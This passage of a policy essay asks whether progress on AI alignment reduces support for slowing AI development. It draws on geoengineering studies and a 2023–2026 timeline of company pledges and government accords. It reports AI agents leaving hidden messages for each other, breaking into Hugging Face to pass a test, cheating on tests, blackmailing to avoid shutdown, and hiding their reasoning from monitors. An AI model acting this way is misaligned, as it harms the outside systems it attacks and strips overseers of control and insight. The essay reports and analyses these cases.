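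In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument* (2014), an early study, Corner and Pidgeon gave 610 people in Britain a fact sheet quoting an invented scientist. In one version he warned that countries would use geoengineering as an excuse not to cut emissions, and in another he welcomed the chance to carry on driving and flying. People found the warning more convincing, but people sceptical about climate change were more likely to say that geoengineering would reduce their own motivation to change their behaviour.

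Later experiments measured support for climate policies more directly, and their results conflict. *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019) found that some descriptions of geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions. *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) found that people who learned about geoengineering were more likely to support a national carbon tax.

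Survey answers may differ from behavior, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, also recorded donations to climate charities and clicks on climate petitions. They found no significant moral hazard among 2,284 Americans. An equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out an effect larger than a chosen size, supported the conclusion that there was no meaningful effect.

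In the largest experiment, about 340,000 people on Facebook saw messages connected with an American environmental charity. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) found that mentioning geoengineering neither attracted people to the charity's cause nor put them off, except when the messengers or framings were extreme. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025), a study of 2,509 US residents, found that balanced information had no average effect on support for cutting emissions and may have increased it among people who had been less supportive.

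That last study also suggests that geoengineering doesn't reassure people because a proposal to dim the sun is itself alarming. People who read about it tended to become more convinced that climate change was a daunting problem that nobody could solve without cutting emissions. News about AI safeguards could have the same effect if it describes elaborate systems for catching models that deceive their developers. News that models have become trustworthy is more likely to reassure people, because it describes a problem going away.

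Most of these experiments also used balanced descriptions that mentioned the risks, while AI companies announce their safety results in their own words. Since both Raimi's and Merk's teams found that framing mattered, the null results may not hold for a well-funded publicity campaign.

### Safer cars and faster drivers

Risk compensation is also called the Peltzman effect, after Peltzman's study of car safety rules. From the mid-1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Peltzman used accident data from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them. In 1975 he reported that the actual death rate was about the same as his prediction. His data suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars but more pedestrians were being killed, as one would expect if protected drivers had become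 less careful.

Later economists mostly found much less compensation. John Graham and Steven Garber reanalysed the data in 1984 and showed that Peltzman's result depended heavily on how he had set up his statistical model. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt use across the United States from 1983 to 1997. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that drivers who wore them endangered other people more.

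Racing drivers have more to gain from taking extra risks than ordinary drivers, for whom arriving a minute earlier is rarely worth much. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit reported in 2007 that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series, did race more recklessly as their cars became safer. AI developers have more in common with racing drivers than with commuters, so the reassuring results from ordinary roads may not apply to them.

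### From citizens to companies and governments

Corner and Pidgeon distinguish between people relaxing their own efforts, people expecting others to relax, and politicians putting less money and effort into existing policies. The geoengineering experiments mostly test the effect on individual citizens. For AI, the political effect matters more, because a few companies and governments decide how fast development goes and each watches its rivals.

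Merk's co-author Gernot Wagner makes a similar point about the climate in *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (DeWeerdt, 2024), where he says he thinks public opinion matters much less than "what vested interests want". American AI policy in autumn 2026 fits that view. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump opposed slowing down for fear of helping China, even though most Americans thought AI was moving too fast and 67% disapproved of his handling of it.

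Voters may still gain influence if AI becomes a major election issue. Days before the November midterms, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. But a few executives and officials who wrongly believe that alignment is nearly solved could hinder a slowdown more than millions of reassured voters could. An experiment with legislators' staff, regulators and AI company employees would therefore be more useful than another public poll, even with far fewer participants.

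## What companies and governments did from 2023 to December 2026

Executives and officials have more influence over the pace of AI than voters do, so their actions since 2023 are a rough test of whether news about alignment changes support for a slowdown. If good news weakens support, they should have been least willing to slow down when researchers were most optimistic. If failures strengthen support, they should have become more willing after the worst failure became public.

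Support for a slowdown rose sharply after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. But Anthropic had already asked for a way to pause almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Anthropic's reason was that AI was taking over AI research. Several researchers who reported real progress on alignment also wanted the option to slow down. By December 2026 there was no clear sign that AI development had slowed.

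### Promises to pause

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it. Developers ignored it, as the institute acknowledged in its *Statement* (2026). Musk announced his own AI company in July 2023.

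The leading companies then promised to pause under certain conditions. In September 2023 Anthropic said it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities, and OpenAI published a similar framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves.

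Under a rule like this, better safety methods make a pause less likely, as the companies intended. But each company sets its own limits and can change them. By 2026 critics were complaining that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop unilaterally.

### Good news about alignment

Early in 2025, models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were lying to users and cheating on programming tests. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was worried enough to write an internal memo about it. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he wrote that the memo "didn't age well". In automated audits, Anthropic's November 2025 model misbehaved less than its September model, which had misbehaved less than the models from May. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as the November model. A fairly simple set of extra training data had almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour,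 which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

Leike also warned that this was alignment "on easy mode", because researchers could still read and understand what their models did. Nobody yet knew how to align a system whose work people could not follow.

The good news reassured some experts. Researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

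Supporters of a slowdown worry about this kind of reassurance, although neither man is reported to have opposed limits. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, instead took the evidence as a reason for more effort, because he believed effort could reduce the problem. He thought the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments had the will to coordinate internationally and developers invested heavily in safety.

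In March 2026, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a similarly mixed assessment in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory). He wrote that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Leike and Barak both signed the July statement by AI company employees, so at least these two believed alignment was progressing and also wanted the tools for a slowdown.

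### Anthropic asks for a way to pause

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this news pushed the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. The alarm was mainly about the model's capabilities rather than its alignment.

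On 4 June Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic described how much of the company's work Claude had taken over and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human involvement. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

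Anthropic called for a global mechanism that could slow or pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company loosely modeled this mechanism on arms control for intermediate-range missiles. Anthropic said the leading developers would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

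Some readers doubted Anthropic's motives. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public a few days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

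### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents had already started to misbehave by then, but the public didn't know. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for other agents during training. An internal team noticed some of these messages later that month, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise what the messages meant.

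OpenAI then resumed a cybersecurity test, and agents taking it broke into outside systems. When Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI had not yet linked it to its own models. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff made the link on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July.

On 26 August OpenAI published its full account, alongside an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The investigation found that the attack was much larger than people had believed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

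The agents were trying to pass a test that was partly too hard for them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Some agents tried increasingly forbidden methods, though the break-in did not improve their scores. Many continued after they had found the answer, because they wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it.

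Commentators disagree about how much this shows about the models' aims. One critic quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* compares such tests to locking someone in a liquor store and then calling them a drunk. The critic also reports that the same models behave well in ordinary use. Amodei takes the incident more seriously. He thinks equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

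OpenAI worked out much of what had happened by using improved monitors to search the agents' written reasoning. Alignment research produced these monitors, which helped turn a puzzling break-in into well-documented evidence of danger. Without them, outsiders might have seen little more than a serious security lapse.

### The July statement

More than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July (date from Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The statement came a week after OpenAI's disclosure but does not mention the attack.

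Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. The organisers needed a text that staff at several rival companies would accept, so they probably started work before 21 July. The attack may have persuaded more people to sign without prompting the request.

The signers' published comments on *Pacing the Frontier* also suggest that speed was a major concern. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had spent three years on capability tests, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up.

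Politicians paid more attention to the break-ins. Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, said in *STATEMENT* on 4 August that he supported the employees because OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped. In September, the New York State Assembly published a similar argument from the sponsors of state AI safety laws, who warned that essential systems were at risk if researchers could not reliably stop models from going rogue.

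### The week of 12 September

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. He reported meaningful progress on alignment and wrote that the company's new GPT-6 Astra was "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor. But he also reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, because the models were getting better at controlling what they wrote in it and could do more without writing anything down.

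Pachocki wanted companies to direct automated research towards alignment and to slow down when they lacked confidence in the results. He thought the best argument for continuing quickly was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. That argument becomes stronger as alignment improves, since nobody would want a misaligned system defending them. Even so, he concluded that no lab could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

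Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he thought Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and that he left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares.

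Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. that Saturday, 12 September (all times are Washington time, as given by Berkowitz). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed work.

| Date in 2026 | Who asked for a slower pace or the means to achieve one | Recent news about alignment | Main reason given |
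|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | Audits had found less misalignment in newer models | AI was taking over AI research |
| 28 July | 1,171 employees of AI companies | OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before | AI research might soon be automated |
| 6 September | Pachocki | GPT-6 Astra was better aligned, but the full reports on the attack had just come out | Alignment and monitoring were not good enough |
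| 12 September | Amodei, then Musk, Altman and Hassabis | The same, plus Coxon's resignation | For Amodei, faster AI research and the attack |

### Failure, speed, votes or money

The attack best explains why so many executives spoke out when they did. Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, and Amodei named it as one of his two reasons. But it can't explain Anthropic's call in June. Also, not every company that had a failure of its own wanted to slow down. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment, yet its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The company was divided, since at least three senior employees, including its chief AI scientist, had signed the July statement.

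Faster AI research better explains the content of the requests. It was Anthropic's reason in June, the employees' reason in July and the first of Amodei's two reasons in September. But research had been speeding up for months, so that doesn't explain why several leaders agreed within nine hours. The attack and the resignation probably turned a growing worry into a public position. The speedup also made the attack more frightening, because Amodei feared what similarly misaligned agents could do once they were more capable.

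The midterm elections on 3 November may have mattered more to politicians. The day after the endorsements, with 51 days left before the vote, Berkowitz wrote that legislators had suddenly realised they could gain support by cracking down on AI. Company leaders therefore had a reason to offer limits of their own before Congress imposed harsher ones. The election was probably not their only reason, because Pachocki and Kaplan were still publishing data to help companies agree on limits weeks after it.

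Commercial interest is the hardest explanation to rule out. A leading company might want a slowdown that preserves its position, which would fit Anthropic's support and Meta's opposition. Musk's company was not among the leaders, but he also supported a slowdown, perhaps because it would help him catch up. Since self-interest could explain either support or opposition, these endorsements are weak evidence of self-interest. Coxon is a clearer case because he gave up shares to leave.

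All of this happened within about 14 weeks, and there is no comparable case without the attack. The episode shows that support for a slower pace can grow among researchers and executives while measured alignment is improving, but not whether support would have grown faster without that improvement, or whether the leaders would have spoken out without the attack.

China is a partial comparison, because people there could read about the same attack but Berkowitz found no similar change of mood. So even a dramatic alignment failure may not create support for a slowdown in a country with different companies, politics and fears. A long period of good audit results without another serious incident would better test whether alignment progress falsely reassures people. If executives then stopped asking for limits, although nobody had shown that more capable models would be safe, alignment progress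 would be a likely cause.

### Are the companies sincere?

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, it would show that they wanted "regulatory capture" (rules that favour the companies being regulated) or were running "an election-season psyop".

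ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for new legislation or an exemption from competition law. He promised to follow Anthropic in allowing embedded evaluators. He also wrote that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs.

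That is a weaker commitment than Sacks had asked for. Better safety work may slow a company down, but the company can still go as fast as that work allows. If researchers find ways to make safety cases with less work, companies will slow down less, even if they all keep this commitment.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He also thinks evaluators without government power behind them will end up serving the industry. If companies pay them well, they will depend on that money, and if they earn much less than the staff around them, they will eventually apply for jobs at those companies.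 He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Altman partly addressed the point about shares by saying that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not mean it lacked money to expand.

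Amodei's later proposals answer some of Karpf's complaints. In November he wrote that the law should require embedded evaluators, that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm even if it complies with AI legislation. A company seeking only to protect itself from rivals and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for that liability rule. Karpf would still prefer regulators to use their existing powers more aggressively, without letting the industry design its own oversight.

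### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies that train frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

- Controls inside the company monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, during training and in use, and stop them from hacking into systems they are not supposed to enter.
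- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. It does not limit the pace of development, but the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could discuss a limit at those meetings.

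The US government responded to a series of alignment failures by asking for better safety controls, not slower development. This is the clearest case in the record of safety work being used as a political alternative to a slowdown. Sacks had challenged the companies to slow down two weeks earlier, but now praised them for "accepting responsibility". Amodei called the accord only "a start".

But the accord probably did not prevent a stricter federal agreement. Trump already opposed slowing down because he feared it would help China, and he had resisted new AI safety rules. The accord's controls could also be useful in a later slowdown, since auditors already working inside the companies could check whether they were complying with limits on pace. How useful the controls would be depends on whether alignment researchers can give the auditors reliable tests.

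### Washington and Beijing

Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in late September. The White House announced that the two countries would set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network during a failed test, for example, a hotline could keep officials in Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an attack by the US government.

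The hotline doesn't limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating about nuclear tests in 1958 and set up their own hotline in June 1963. Weeks later they agreed to ban tests in the air, space and sea, but after five years of negotiations, the hotline was hardly the reason for the treaty.

Xi had said at a conference in Shanghai in July that AI must be "secure and controllable". That position could support common safety standards, but it does not commit China to advancing more slowly. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They expected Washington to tighten controls on Chinese AI. Calls for restraint are harder to trust when each side suspects the other of using them to protect or gain a lead.

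Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement that both countries will test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit for AI systems that improve themselves would be hardest. He argues that trying is worthwhile because each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." He would also keep restricting chip exports to China, which may make Chinese officials more suspicious of his proposals.

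Alignment research could contribute most to the middle option, an agreement to test models, because countries can reach one only if both trust the tests. The ban on dangerous uses needs much less of this research, and a speed limit based on computing power would too.

### Proposals for binding limits

In November Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

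The first three principles would improve what governments know, and the last two would restrict what companies can do. Alignment progress affects both sets of principles. Evaluators need better measures of alignment to judge whether a model is safe, and legislators may relax a speed limit if those measures show improvement. Amodei still opposes a full stop, partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

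Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to do more and should not weaken liability. He adds that liability alone isn't enough, because the companies' incentives differ from the public's. He also thinks that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. He and Amodei still disagree about how safe careful engineering can make superintelligence.

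Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want much stricter limits, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to the magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the title suggests, the magazine objects that the ban would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.

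Good alignment results would probably weaken support for the pause more than support for the ban, because a government can end a pause once it is satisfied with the safeguards. The bill may also have made companies more willing to accept milder limits. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others set. By early December, neither Amodei's principles nor the Sanders–Casar bill had become law.

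### Has development slowed?

In response to the attack, OpenAI stored away the model most responsible for it and postponed some of its most advanced training runs. Anthropic later announced short delays, which Lifland expects to have only a small effect. But on the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 (lower is better). These data should eventually make it easier to tell whether OpenAI is slowing down. Pachocki admitted that they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought common safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures "in kind" 12 days later. OpenAI gave up a little secrecy in the hope that its rival would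 do the same, and Anthropic then did, which is a small example of the cooperation a slowdown would need.

In an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, the company makes a year's worth of its earlier progress in just over seven weeks. The acceleration began five months before the public learned of the attack and seven months before the September endorsements.

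The figures show no clear evidence of a slowdown since then, but one could easily have gone undetected. METR drew two straight lines through the data, meeting in February, so the later line would hide a second change of pace in the autumn. Falling loss alone also can't show whether OpenAI would have accelerated even more without its delays.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less alarming explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, according to gw, and then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rate may be a temporary burst of catching up. Progress would slow when the burst ended, and an observer who didn't know this could mistake the change for deliberate restraint.

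The data also arrived too early to test the September promises. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, as gw notes, so a run that started on 12 September would finish between mid-December and mid-January. The company would then have to train the model further and test it. The first models that could reflect a decision made that day are therefore likely to appear in 2027.
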